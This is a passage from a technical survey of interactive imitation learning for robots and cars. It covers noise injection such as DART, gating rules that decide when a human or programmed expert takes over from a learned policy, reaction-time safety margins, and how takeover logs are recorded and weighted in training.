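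2 · l_max · t · √ε_gap,

where l_max is the largest probability of disagreement in any state. The proof then substitutes √ε_train for l_max and arrives at

extra cost ≤ uT√ε_train + uT(T + 1)√ε_train √ε_gap.

This substitution isn't valid. The limit ε_train holds only in the states of the data set, while l_max must also cover states that the learner reaches and the controller avoids. Whether the learner does well in those states is exactly what covariate shift puts in doubt. Without a further assumption, l_max can be as high as 1, which leaves

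extra cost ≤ uT√ε_train + uT(T + 1)√ε_gap.

For a run of 1,000 steps with u = 5, ε_train = 1/10,000 and ε_gap = 1/T², or one in a million, the published bound is 50 + 50 = 100. The corrected bound is 50 + 5,005 = 5,055, which is above the maximum possible total cost of 1,000. The second term still grows only in proportion to T, but better training no longer reduces it. Reducing it to about 5 would require an ε_gap of 1/T⁴, or one in a trillion.

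Such small values conflict with the purpose of the method. If the executed actions and the learner's actions follow normal distributions with the same spread, a divergence of one millionth allows their averages to differ by 0.14% of one standard deviation. For a learner whose steering has a standard deviation of 1 degree, that is about a thousandth of a degree, far too little to steer around a tree. In the experiments, the controller could avoid obstacles because λ was small enough to let it depart from the learner, but the theorem requires a λ large enough to prevent such departures.

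A smaller problem with the proof is that it measures disagreement as the probability that two random draws differ, which is always 1 for continuous motor speeds. Using the total variation distance between the action distributions instead fixes this step. The substitution for l_max can't be fixed without assuming that the learner is accurate outside its training data. The low crash rates and long flights don't depend on the proof, but they are evidence only about simulated canyons and forests.

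### Errors added to the expert's commands

PLATO needs a controller that can account for the learner's preferred actions when it plans. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) proposed a method that also works with a human expert. Software adds random noise to the expert's commands during a demonstration, so the robot keeps going slightly wrong and the expert has to correct it. The labels are the expert's commands without the noise. The data show how to recover from small errors even though the learner never drives.

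The noise should resemble the errors of the finished policy, which doesn't exist yet. DART therefore works in rounds:

1. Record demonstrations with the current noise.
2. Train a policy on them.
3. Compare the policy's commands with the expert's in the recorded states.
4. Adjust the noise to resemble the differences, and return to step 1.

For several commands at once, let Σ be the covariance matrix of these differences, that is, the average of their squares and cross products. As Wang and Kantor restate the method, the next noise has the covariance

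(α/T) · Σ / tr(Σ),

where tr(Σ) is the sum of the diagonal entries. The matrix determines how the noise is divided among the commands. If the squared error in steering is on average four times that in throttle, so is the squared noise. The number α sets the overall amount, and it is an estimate of the finished policy's total squared error over a run. The engineer has to guess it or tune it.

DART chooses the noise under which the expert would be most likely to issue the learner's commands. *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021) restates the reasoning behind this choice. The covariate shift is at most T√(KL/2), where KL is the divergence between the learner's runs and the noisy expert's, and choosing the noise this way reduces that divergence.

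In simulated walking and running tasks, DART performed as well as DAgger. On complex tasks, such as controlling a humanoid, DART's noise lowered the expert's total reward by only 5% during collection, while the policies that DAgger ran earned 80% less than the expert. Laskey and colleagues also had people train a Toyota robot to reach for an object in clutter, and DART performed 62% better on average than cloning.

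Laskey, Lee and Goldberg (2017) report in a shorter article, also called *DART*, that four people took part in that comparison. The three researchers also used 50 demonstrations to teach a robot to make a bed. With unfamiliar objects on the bed, the DART policy covered 97% of it with the sheet, while the cloned policy covered 63%. They had begun adding noise partly because of an earlier study in which ten people each trained a robot and cloning outperformed DAgger. Pan and colleagues cite the same study when they warn about human labels.

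Random noise only roughly imitates a policy's errors. A policy tends to repeat the same mistake in the same situation, while independent noise partly cancels out. Over 50 steps, a constant steering error of 1 degree adds up to 50 degrees, but independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 degree typically adds up to only about 7. The policy may therefore drift farther from the expert's path than the demonstrations do. Laskey, Lee and Goldberg planned to study noise that matches how the robot's errors develop over time.

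Later theory gave a stronger reason for the method. In an unstable system, training only on recordings of the expert can leave the error growing exponentially. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* shows that adding noise to the executed commands can limit that growth. The analysis assumes that the expert's action depends only on the current state, but people often act on a plan they formed earlier, and noise can hide that plan from the learner. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) tested noise with a scripted expert that also follows an earlier plan. The noise improved performance at some settings, but the paper doesn't treat the experiment as a clean test because noise can hide the expert's plan.

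### Noise added after the recording

With DART, a person still has to control a robot that keeps deviating slightly from their commands, and a wrong guess for α means collecting the demonstrations again. Several methods from 2026 add the noise on the computer instead of on the robot.

Wang and Kantor record takeovers without noise and then generate disturbed states around them. Software computes a short movement from each disturbed state back to the recorded path and uses it as the label. To choose the amount of noise, they have the policy follow recorded movements in a simulator, where a mixture of its own and the expert's actions controls the robot. They measure how far the robot strays at different mixtures and extrapolate to the policy acting alone.

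They tested this with a simulated arm that reaches past obstacles in two dimensions. A cloned policy succeeded in 68.0% of attempts. After five rounds of takeovers, success was 87.3% without the added noise and 89.3% with it. Noise improved success by an average of 2.8 percentage points over the rounds, and the method matched the best of five fixed noise levels without the need to try all five. In a more realistic simulation of an arm reaching for an engine lever, takeovers alone barely changed the cloned policy's 58.0% success rate. Takeovers with noise raised it to 68.8% after one round and 63.4% after two, with standard errors of more than 4 points.

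The best fixed noise level, measured in typical movements per time step, fell as the policy improved, from between 8 and 16 in the first round to between 2 and 4 by the fourth. A level of 16 in the fifth round gave 84.8%, worse than using no noise. A fixed amount of noise can therefore help at first and do harm later, which supports DART's idea of matching the noise to the current policy. The expert in both tests was a planning program, and Wang and Kantor haven't yet tried the method with people or on a physical robot.

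Park and Lee (2026), in *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, use only existing demonstrations. Their policies predict 20 actions at a time. During training, Park and Lee slightly change the robot's recorded joint positions but leave the scene unchanged. They require only the last ten predicted actions to match the demonstration, so the policy can use the first ten to return to it. Ordinary noise augmentation would require all 20 to match.

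On 51 simulated tasks, this raised average success for all six methods tested. A transformer policy, for instance, improved from 57.4% to 67.7%, compared with 59.3% for ordinary noise augmentation. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because its results use the best noise setting for each task. The policies also received exact measurements of the scene instead of camera images. Changing the position of a car with a camera also changes its view, so the software would have to produce a matching image, as Pomerleau's did in 1990.

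*Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) addresses that problem with a method that learns from the demonstrations which observations and actions belong together, then generates new observation-action pairs. The method needs no model of the robot's motion and no hand-chosen noise.

All these methods avoid the risk of letting a poor policy drive, but they rely on an assumption about how the robot moves back to the recorded path. Software can easily compute a plausible return movement for an arm that accepts joint positions as commands. For a car sliding on dirt, it would need an accurate model of the tyres and the surface, and an inaccurate one would produce wrong labels.

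### Letting only certified policies drive

The remaining option is to let the learner do all the driving, but only after its policy passes a mathematical check. Vu and colleagues did this in 2026 for a small car that follows a lane. Their check uses a Lyapunov function, a single number that measures how far the car is from its intended path and heading and how fast those errors are changing. If the number is certain to fall at every step until the errors are gone, the car is stable under the learner's policy.

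The check tests whether the largest eigenvalue of a certain matrix is negative. During training, a penalty grows as the eigenvalue approaches zero. If an update still causes the policy to fail the check, the software either moves the network's weights to the nearest values that pass or continues training until the policy passes. The policy can collect data only after it passes, and the expert then labels the states it reaches.

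Unlike with mixing and noise, as long as a certified policy drives alone, nothing overrides its actions, so the data follows its own state distribution. The next policy may still visit different states, as in plain DAgger, but the safeguard adds no further shift.

On the physical car, which moved at 0.15 m/s, data from certified policies improved all three types of policy that Vu and colleagues trained. The typical distance from the path fell from 5.7 to 4.7 cm for the cloned policy, from 5.6 to 3.9 cm for one trained on the later cost of its actions, and from 4.3 to 3.9 cm for one trained with both objectives and the stability penalty. The expert's typical distance was 4.2 cm.

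The gains show that DAgger helped, but not what the certificate contributed. All six policies in the experiment had one, including the plain cloned policy, and Vu and colleagues made no comparison with uncertified data collection. The certificate also applies to a simplified model of the car, with small steering angles and tyres that respond in proportion to slip. In that model, it guarantees that errors eventually vanish. The Lyapunov number can only fall, which also limits how far the car can swing out first, but that limit depends on the starting errors and may be wider than the lane. The certificate doesn't cover mistakes in detecting the lane.

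Vu and colleagues also supplemented the certificate by having the expert act as a safety supervisor during data collection, intervening when the car violated preset conditions. They don't report how often this happened, so it isn't clear how much of the driving in the data the certified policy did.

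## Choosing when control passes to the expert

A gate switches control between the learner and the expert during a run, depending on what the robot is doing, whereas with mixing schedules, added noise and certificates, that choice is made before the run starts. The gate determines in which states the learner may act, and often also which states the expert labels. Some gates are programs that estimate disagreement, uncertainty or risk, and others are people who can take over the controls.

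### Gates based on disagreement

A simple gate gives the expert control wherever the learner would do something very different. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, built a method called SafeDAgger on this idea. They measure the disagreement in state s as the squared distance between the learner's action and the expert's,

e(s) = ‖π(s) − π*(s)‖²,

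where π* is the expert. The learner may drive where e(s) is at most a threshold τ.

Computing e(s) requires an expert action at every step, which Zhang and Cho wanted to avoid. They therefore train a second network, the safety policy, to predict from the camera image whether e(s) exceeds τ. When it predicts a large disagreement, the expert drives, and only those states are added to the training data, with the expert's labels. In a car-racing simulator, with a rule-based controller as the expert, SafeDAgger needed fewer labels than DAgger, and its policies completed more laps without a crash. Zhang and Cho suspect that concentrating on difficult states helped.

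The method is weakest when the safety policy fails to predict a large disagreement between the learner and the expert. The learner then acts and the state gets no label, so neither network learns from the mistake. If the safety policy catches 90% of 1,000 states with large disagreements, the other 100 stay out of the data. These missed states may well have something in common, such as glare on the camera, because both networks see the same image, so the gap can persist from round to round. The safety policy also faces covariate shift, since its first training data come from runs that the expert drove.

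### Gates based on uncertainty

A single threshold on disagreement between learner and expert is too strict on an empty road and too loose beside a wall. In *DropoutDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017) tried to correct this by also measuring how sure the learner is. They sampled several actions from its network for the same observation, each time with a random part of the network switched off. The learner may act if at least a share p of the sampled actions lies within a distance τ of the expert's action. The robot then executes the average of the sampled actions.

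Suppose the expert would steer at 0 degrees, τ is 3 degrees and p is 0.6. In a familiar state, ten queries might all give angles between −2 and 2 degrees, so the learner drives. In an unfamiliar state, they might spread evenly from −15 to 15 degrees. Their average is still 0, so a gate based on disagreement with the expert would accept it. But only two of the ten angles lie within 3 degrees of the expert's, so the expert drives.

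Menda and colleagues scored the learner alone and the combination of learner and expert separately. On a simulated two-legged runner, DropoutDAgger was the only method that let the learner act without lowering the combination's reward during collection. Its learner improved about as fast as those of the other DAgger variants. In a second test, a simulated car had to leave a room using noisy distance readings, while the expert knew the car's exact position. Gating on disagreement kept this car safe too but produced a worse learner. Stricter settings of DropoutDAgger made the learner perform only as well as cloning, because the expert did most of the driving. For the runner, "safety" means distance covered, which is only a rough stand-in for harm.

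In Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, the same researchers replaced the repeated queries with a group of separately trained networks. The learner acts only if

‖ā − a*‖² ≤ τ and σ² ≤ χ,

where ā is the networks' average action, a* is the expert's action, σ² is the variance of the networks' actions, and χ is a second threshold. The reasoning is that experts keep away from danger, so an unfamiliar state is more likely to be close to it.

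Menda and colleagues compared the two conditions on a simulated pendulum, with thresholds set so that each condition let the learner act in an equally large part of the state space. The limit on variance kept the learner near states already in the data. The limit on disagreement also let it act in scattered places where it happened to agree with the expert. On the simulated runner, limiting variance alone produced a better learner than limiting disagreement alone for the same loss of safety, and using both limits did better still.

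An unfamiliar situation is not necessarily dangerous. An empty car park is harmless even if the expert never drove there, while a familiar road can become dangerous when the car ahead brakes. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows a simulated drive in which a vehicle ahead turned suddenly. The expert considered a takeover necessary, but the learner's uncertainty stayed below the threshold for requesting one.

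This kind of gate also works against the purpose of DAgger, because it lets the learner go only a little beyond the existing data. The expert's labels for these new states make the learner more certain there, so the gate can let it go further in the next round. A state far from the expert's path may enter the data only after many rounds, or may never enter it.

### Separate rules for taking and returning control

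ThriftyDAgger, which Hoque and colleagues published in 2021, adds an estimate of risk. As Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, describe it, a group of policies estimates how novel a state is, and a Q-function, which predicts how a run will go after a given action, estimates the risk. The expert takes over if either value is too high:

novelty(s) > δ₁ or risk(s, a) > δ₂.

A familiar state can trigger a takeover if the learner's action there is dangerous. Cai and colleagues report that ThriftyDAgger returns control to the learner only once its action is close enough to the expert's.

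Using separate thresholds for taking and returning control prevents rapid switching between the expert and the learner. Suppose the expert takes over a drifting car at 0.6 metres from the lane centre and returns control as soon as the car is back inside 0.6 metres. The learner soon drifts out again, and the data fill up with tiny corrections at that distance. If the expert instead keeps control until the car is 0.2 metres from the centre, the data from each takeover include a full recovery. However, the learner then restarts from a position and heading that the expert chose, so a wider gap between the thresholds reduces switching but adds more states that the learner didn't create.

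With ThriftyDAgger, the engineer must also set a target for how often the expert takes over. Cai and colleagues object that such a gate doesn't adjust as the learner improves and keeps passing control to the expert in states the learner has already mastered.

### A watching person as the gate

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, left the decision to the human expert. The person watches the learner drive, takes control when the situation looks unsafe, brings the car back and then returns control. Only the steps under human control enter the data. If P is the set of states that the person considers safe, the new data are

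{ (o(s), π*(s)) : s outside P },

where o(s) is what the learner's sensors register. In practice, the person keeps control until the car is safely back inside P.

The main argument is that people give worse labels when they can't feel how the car responds. DAgger without mixing gives them no such feedback. With random mixing, the car follows the person's steering only some of the time, which feels to the person like a delay. People then change how they steer, often by overcorrecting, and the learner copies the changed behaviour. Similar overcorrection by pilots can make an aircraft oscillate. Switching between two controllers can also make the car unstable, even when each would be stable alone.

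Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with stationary cars about 30 metres apart, which the learner had to weave between. Cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger all started from a policy trained on 10,000 human labels, then collected about 2,000 more labels each in every one of five rounds. In DAgger, the person's share of control began at 85% and was multiplied by 0.85 each round. In simulation, the HG-DAgger policies left the road and hit obstacles less often, and improved more steadily. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the learner had more control. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent steering delay had degraded the labels, but they didn't measure label quality separately.

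Kelly and colleagues repeated the comparison on a real car with simulated obstacles and a safety driver on board. The cloned policy collided once and left the road six times, the DAgger policy did each once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. The reported rates imply that the first two policies each drove about a kilometre. A policy that leaves the road once per kilometre on average would stay on it for a full kilometre 37% of the time, so the car test can't distinguish HG-DAgger from DAgger. Kelly and colleagues regard the result only as a reason for further trials.

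The learned policies drove without human help in the tests, but the experiment doesn't isolate the gate's effect because HG-DAgger also changed the person's control over the car and which states were labelled, along with when control switched. The equal label counts also don't include the time the person spent watching.

HG-DAgger also produces a threshold on the learner's doubt that could be used after training. The learner is a group of networks, and its doubt is the length of the vector of variances of their outputs. The software logs the doubt at every takeover, and the threshold is the average over the last quarter of the log, when the learner was most like the finished policy. Kelly and colleagues tested the finished policy in simulation. From states below the threshold, it had 0.6 collisions per kilometre and left the road 0.6 times per kilometre. From states above the threshold, those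 rates were 7.5 and 12.1. They suggest using the threshold to hand control to a cautious controller after training, but they didn't test using it to switch control.

The four kinds of gate leave different gaps in the data:

| Method | States that receive new labels | States that go missing |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | Those the safety policy flags | Disagreements it fails to predict, and whatever the learner would have done after a flagged state |
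| DropoutDAgger, EnsembleDAgger | All states in the run | States the learner could reach only by driving on through unfamiliar ones |
| ThriftyDAgger | Those during a takeover | States the learner could reach only by driving on through novel or risky ones |
| HG-DAgger | Those during a takeover | Labels for the approach to the takeover, and whatever the learner would have done after it |

### Reaction time and the safety margin

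The car keeps moving between the moment a gate should react and the moment the expert has control. If it drifts sideways at speed v, the limit is L metres from the lane centre and the delay is t, the reaction must begin no later than

x = L − vt.

If a car drifts from the lane centre at 0.5 m/s and must stay within 1.0 m of it, a person who needs 1.0 s to take control must start reacting at 0.5 m, while an automatic gate that needs 0.2 s can wait until 0.9 m. These figures assume that the drift ends as soon as the expert has control. If steering slows the drift by only 0.5 m/s², the car travels another 0.25 m, so the person must start at 0.25 m and the gate at 0.65 m. At a drift of 1.0 m/s, the person would have to start reacting at the lane centre, before any deviation was visible, even if the drift ended as soon as they had control. Kelly and colleagues accordingly advise against HG-DAgger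 where the expert can't recognise danger and react quickly.

The learner keeps driving during the delay, so the missing states also depend on how fast the car drifts. At 0.5 m/s, both datasets include the learner's driving up to 1.0 m. At 0.1 m/s, the person has control by 0.6 m and the automatic gate by 0.92 m. The person's data therefore lack slow drifts between 0.6 and 1.0 m, while the automatic gate's data lack them only between 0.92 and 1.0 m. Neither dataset includes any driving beyond 1.0 m. A policy trained on the person's takeovers may later drift slowly to 0.8 m with no safeguard in place, and its only labels at that distance come from cars that arrived faster and at a steeper angle.

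Delay also affects the threshold that HG-DAgger learns, because the software logs the doubt when the person takes control, not when they first see the danger. In the example with a 0.5 m/s drift, the person would begin to react at 0.5 m, but the software would log the doubt at 1.0 m. If doubt rises towards the edge, an automatic gate with that threshold would react at 1.0 m and take control at 1.1 m, past the limit.

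### Early and late takeovers

Suppose an engineer can set the automatic gate to either 0.5 m or 0.9 m. The learner drifts past 0.5 m a hundred times, always at 0.5 m/s, and would correct 60 of those drifts itself before reaching 0.9 m. The expert also brings the car back at 0.5 m/s.

| | Gate at 0.5 m | Gate at 0.9 m |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 100 | 40 |
| Distance from centre when the expert has control | 0.6 m | 1.0 m |
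| Expert driving in total | 120 s | 80 s |
| Crossings of the limit if 1% of reactions take 0.5 s | None | 0.4 on average |
| Learner's own recoveries in the data | None | 60 |

Passing control to the expert late takes less of the expert's time and shows that the learner can often recover alone, but it leaves no time for a slow reaction. It also provides labels from states farther off course, which should help a policy that later drives without the safeguard, though this needs to be tested.

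*TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the timing of the takeover most directly. A simulated robot arm had to open a drawer and grasp an object whose pose differed from the training data. The expert, a program written for the task, took over at one of six fixed time steps and completed the run. Zhao and colleagues kept the starting policy, the number of expert actions and the training settings the same for every takeover time. When tested without help, the new policy succeeded in 42% of runs if the expert had taken over at once and in 78% if the expert had waited until step 80.

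This design comes closer to isolating the effect of timing than the other experiments here, but the number of runs could also explain part of the gain. A later takeover uses fewer expert actions per run, so the same budget of actions covers more runs. If the task takes 200 steps, for instance, a budget of 6,000 expert actions is enough for 30 complete runs or 50 takeovers at step 80. The experiment also tests only one task, in a simulator, where a bad grasp does no damage.

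Waiting longer doesn't always help. Zhao and colleagues compared their own gate with complete expert demonstrations and with a rule that called the expert only after a failure, as a stand-in for HG-DAgger. Waiting for failure produced a worse policy than complete demonstrations in 12 of 15 combinations of task and policy. Average success was 47% with the failure rule, 49% with complete demonstrations and 70% with Zhao and colleagues' gate. The comparison used equal numbers of expert actions, and the policies were tested without assistance. The gates also differed in which runs they interrupted, so the differences in success can't be attributed to timing alone.

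Their gate monitors the signals passing from the part of the robot's policy that processes images and instructions to the part that produces actions. It hands control to the expert when these signals differ too much from those in successful demonstrations. After each takeover, the software adjusts the threshold so that the next one comes earlier if the expert first had to undo the robot's last movement, or later if the policy would have done the same as the expert.

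The poor result for late takeovers need not contradict the value of recovery data, because these policies mostly lacked a skill. The objects had moved to unfamiliar positions or changed in other ways, so expert actions that undid a failed grasp taught little about the new grasp. For a car that steers well but slowly drifts off course, recovery may be the missing skill. The comparison also favours late gates in one respect. Zhao and colleagues kept only the takeovers that ended in success, so one that came too late to save the run did not count against the budget.

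The method again had the highest success rate on a real robot that plugs in a cable. This result is weaker evidence because the paper reports selected sequences of 30 trials.

*Reward-DAgger* is designed to intervene late. A separate model uses the camera images to estimate task progress on a scale from 0 to 1. The expert takes over if the estimate falls steadily by at least 0.05 over 75 steps, or shows no upward trend over 225 steps. Li and colleagues gave each gate the same number of expert actions per round and tested the resulting policies without expert help. In simulation, their method improved success on all four tasks and had the highest final success rate on two.

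In tests on four tasks with a real arm and human experts, each policy had 20 runs per task. The starting policy succeeded in 39 of its 80 runs. After two rounds, Reward-DAgger succeeded in 51, ThriftyDAgger in 42, and a gate based on another measure of uncertainty in 44. Reward-DAgger's lead over that last gate is about 9 percentage points, with a standard error of nearly 8. Because the budgets were equal, the experiment compares whole gates fairly, but it doesn't isolate the effect of taking over earlier or later. ThriftyDAgger often interrupted runs that were going well, so its expert actions also came from different situations.

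Li and colleagues acknowledge that their gate may take several seconds to react to a failure, and that reacting only after a failure has begun limits the gate's use in high-risk settings. A two-second delay would let the drifting car cover the whole metre.

### Learning when an expert would step in

Cai and colleagues tried to match the timing of a human supervisor's interventions without constant supervision. In their method, AIM, the expert supervises the first one or two runs, and a Q-function learns from these when to call for help. Its target is −1 for the expert's own actions and +1 for learner actions that differ from them by more than a set amount. A second training term passes high values back to earlier steps, so that AIM can call for help before the mistake. Control returns to the learner once its actions are close to the expert's again.

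They compared gates in a driving simulator, with a trained network as the expert and the same imitation loss for every method. The learner then drove alone on roads it hadn't trained on:

| Method | Steps driven by the expert | Steps in total | Success alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 2,000 | 2,000 | 33% |
| HG-DAgger | 900 | 2,000 | 61% |
| EnsembleDAgger | 2,000 | 3,600 | 60% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 2,000 | 9,500 | 58% |
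| AIM | 1,900 | 7,700 | 82% |

The expert succeeded in 84% of runs. The comparison with ThriftyDAgger nearly isolates the effect of the gate, because the amounts of expert driving are nearly equal. HG-DAgger had less than half as many labels, because the budget of 2,000 steps includes the time a person spends watching, so that comparison doesn't isolate the gate. All the scores are somewhat optimistic because they average the best checkpoint from each of five training runs.

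Cai and colleagues also trained new policies from scratch on only the expert actions that AIM had requested, which removes any effect of the order in which the learner received the data. These policies did about as well as those trained on data from a method with constant supervision.

Without the training term that looks ahead, success fell from 82% to 57%. This suggests that earlier takeovers help, although the term also extends the gate's estimates to states where the expert had never stepped in. Cai and colleagues report that AIM calls the expert less often as the learner improves. But they set the threshold so that the highest-scoring 5% of the learner's recorded states always lie above it. Expert driving can therefore fall only if takeovers get shorter or new states score lower than old ones. The simulated expert also reacts without delay, so the results don't show how much margin a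 person would need.

### Sharing control during the takeover

In all these methods, either the expert or the learner has full control at each step. Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, combine their commands while a person is correcting a robot arm:

executed action = (1 − α) × person's action + α × policy's action.

The value of α is high when the two commands point the same way, the policy is in a familiar state, and the person pushes gently. If the policy fully agrees and is fully confident, α settles at 0.78 when the person pushes the controller to 30% of its range and at 0.25 when they push it to 50%. If the person pushes in the opposite direction, α is practically zero. The blended action also serves as the training label.

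Smith and colleagues compared this blending method with HG-DAgger on two real tasks. After five rounds, each policy did 20 test runs without human help. The policies trained with blending succeeded in 50% of runs at scooping almonds and 70% at putting a can in a cupboard, compared with 15% and 40% for HG-DAgger. The experiment tests the effect of blending, not of the gate, because a person decided when to step in under both methods. The timing data didn't show whether those decisions differed. Two of the researchers served as the skilled operators, and they knew which method they were using.

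Corrections with blending stayed 14% closer to the existing training data, and the changes of control were smoother. A correction close to what the policy already does may be easier to learn, even though it adds fewer new states. In a simulated coffee-making task, the success rate after three rounds was 27% with blending and 5% with HG-DAgger. It was 23% when the robot executed the blended action but trained on only the human part, so most of the gain came from how the robot moved during corrections.

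Blending also affects the margin. Smith and colleagues measured how long the robot took to follow the person's command closely once a correction had begun. The median was 0.15 s for HG-DAgger, 0.20 s for their method and 1.15 s when α was always 0.5. A lag of 1.15 s plus a reaction time of 1.0 s would let the drifting car travel 1.08 m, which is past the limit even if the car was at the lane centre when the person started to react.

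Fourteen novices also corrected the robot with both methods. In almond scooping, policies trained on their HG-DAgger corrections never completed the task, while their blended corrections improved the starting policy. Full control of the robot, which Kelly and colleagues considered necessary for good labels, was not enough for these novices to provide them.

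## Recording takeovers and training on them

A gate determines when control switches between the learner and the expert, but the training software uses only the log. If the log doesn't record who was in control at each step, a policy trained to imitate it will copy the learner's mistakes along with the expert's corrections.

### What to log at each time step

Six items are enough for all the training methods below:

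- the observation, exactly as the policy received it
- the proposed action
- the executed action
- who had control: the learner, a person, a safety filter or a mixture
- why control changed, such as danger, a failed attempt, a gate's threshold or a planned test
- how the run ended, and whether anyone helped

A takeover log can easily omit the actions the policy would have proposed. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a team led by Chao Yu trained policies on up to 96 robots at once. Their software stops querying the policy while a person has control, which saves computation but leaves no proposed actions in the log for those steps. Engineers can recompute these actions later if they keep the observations and the exact version of the policy. Otherwise, they can't check whether the policy would have chosen the same actions as the person.

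Recordings can also pair an action with the wrong observation. When a robot's control program crashes and restarts, an action computed for an observation from before the crash may arrive late. If the new run records that action, no error message appears. The fleet's software therefore labels every request with the robot, run and step, and discards late replies.

Some methods need only a yes-or-no record of whether a human was in control, which is all that Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues logged in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020). But this record doesn't show whether an operator took over to prevent a crash or out of impatience.

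The outcome of a run also means little without a record of who helped. In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) had a person step in whenever a robot arm was about to fail, so every run ended in success. They found that offline reinforcement learning had difficulty telling good states from bad ones in these data. To deal with this, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, periodically let the learner act without help and judge its competence by its progress during those stretches.

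### The parts of a takeover

Take the car from the previous section, which drifts at 0.5 m/s until a person gains control 1.0 metre from the lane centre, steers back and lets go. A log of this run has five parts, and each needs different treatment:

| Part of the run | What it can teach | If the policy imitates it blindly | If the engineers discard it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner driving | What the learner does when nobody objects | Its small faults become labels | The next policy may lose behaviour that worked |
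| Moments before the takeover | Which states and actions lead to trouble | It learns to repeat the mistake | The approach has no labels, although the correction should begin there |
| Handover | How long the expert took to gain control | It copies hesitation and jerky first movements | The labels begin later in the recovery |
| Expert's recovery | How to get back | It copies overcorrections and may correct when nothing is wrong | The data have no labels from the danger zone |
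| Return of control | Which states the expert considered safe | It may learn to pause | The recovery may stop short of ordinary driving |

The pause occurs because Liu and colleagues' operators moved the arm with a 3D mouse and returned control when they stopped moving the mouse. The last several commands of a takeover could therefore be close to zero.

The log records when the person took over but not when the mistake began. Liu and colleagues estimated this delay from their own operator's reactions. It averaged 2 seconds, or about 15 robot actions, so they treat the 15 actions before every takeover as suspect. In the driving example, the car drifts for a second before the person starts to react, and the reaction takes another second. At 50 commands a second, cutting only the reaction time removes 50 steps and leaves the 50 earlier steps of uncorrected drift in the data as ordinary driving.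 A longer cut would remove more good driving when the person took over early.

If the expert is a conventional controller, it can go back and label the moments before the takeover, so no data has to be discarded. A person would have to provide 600 new labels per run for a 30-second task with 20 commands a second, as Mandlekar and colleagues point out.

### Training on the expert's steps alone

The simplest treatment keeps the original demonstrations, adds the takeover steps and drops everything the learner did. With π for the policy, o for the observation and a for the executed action, the loss is

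L = average over expert steps of ‖π(o) − a‖².

HG-DAgger trains this way, and so does newer work. In *EqC* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), for example, an automatic gate calls the expert, and only the expert's recovery enters the data.

Removing the learner's own steps from the data prevents the next policy from copying the learner's mistakes, but it also discards the learner's successful driving. Mandlekar and colleagues argue that the next policy may then behave quite differently from the last one and fail in new places, where nobody has yet given a correction. Leaving the learner's steps in the data keeps the new policy close to the old one, so it tends to reach the same difficult states, for which the data already contain corrections.

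### Intervention-weighted regression

Mandlekar and colleagues' own method keeps all the steps but draws half of each training batch from the takeovers and half from everything else:

L = average over takeover steps of ‖π(o) − a‖² + average over all other steps of ‖π(o) − a‖².

They derive it by treating the person as somebody who chooses a distribution q over runs. The person tries to maximise

E_q[log R] − KL(q ‖ p),

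where R is the total reward of a run and p is the distribution of runs that the learner would produce alone. The first term favours runs that succeed. The second keeps the runs close to what the learner does anyway, which is why its own steps belong in the data. The policy then clones q. This argument doesn't determine how much weight the takeovers should get. Mandlekar and colleagues chose equal halves because that worked well on all their data sets.

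They tested the method on a simulated arm that had to thread a rod through a ring or load a coffee machine. Remote operators watched a video stream and took over by holding a button on a smartphone and moving it. Every method received the same number of human actions:

| Training data and method | Threading: success | Coffee machine: success |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| More full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
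| Takeovers, expert steps only | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| Takeovers, all steps with equal weight | 74.7% | |
| Takeovers, half of each batch | 87.3% | 87.5% |

In these figures, better policies also collected better data, so the gain doesn't come from the loss alone. Mandlekar and colleagues therefore retrained all the methods on the same recordings. On the threading data collected with HG-DAgger, success was 75.3% with expert steps only, 80.0% with all steps weighted equally, and 87.3% with half of each batch drawn from takeovers. On the data collected with their own method, the same three setups reached 81.3%, 86.0% and 87.3%. Keeping the learner's steps raised success by about 5 points on both datasets. The extra weight on takeovers added 7 points on the first and 1 on the second, but results varied by several points between training runs.

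The policies in these tests received exact object positions instead of camera images, and each score is the best of many checkpoints. The researchers couldn't reach their robots during the pandemic, so they didn't test the policies on a physical robot.

### What the extra weight does to ordinary driving

Suppose a car's log has 10,000 steps, and 400 of them are takeover steps. Drawing half of each batch from the takeovers raises their share from 4% to 50%, so each takeover step counts 0.50/0.04 = 12.5 times as much as in uniform sampling. The other 9,600 steps each count 0.50/0.96 = 0.52 times as much.

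The uneven weights make the average loss noisier. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted steps that would give an average with the same noise:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 10,000² / (400 × 12.5² + 9,600 × 0.52²) ≈ 1,540.

The 10,000 steps give the engineers the statistical precision of only about 1,540, and the true figure is lower because consecutive steps resemble one another. If each takeover lasted one second at 50 commands a second, the 400 steps come from only eight takeovers. Each supplies about 6% of the training signal, so one clumsy correction would strongly affect what the policy learns.

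The weight rises as takeovers become rarer. If takeovers made up 1% of the steps, each takeover step would count 50 times, and the effective sample size would fall to about 400.

In return, the policy can no longer reach a low training error without learning to recover. A policy that is wrong on every takeover step and right on every other step has an error of only 4% with uniform sampling, and training might never reduce it further. When half of each batch comes from takeovers, the same policy has an error of 50%.

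Whether this damages ordinary driving depends on whether the policy can tell the two situations apart. If the camera image clearly shows that the car is at the edge of the lane, a large enough network can learn to steer back there and drive straight everywhere else. The weights then affect how quickly and accurately it learns each behaviour, without forcing a trade-off between them.

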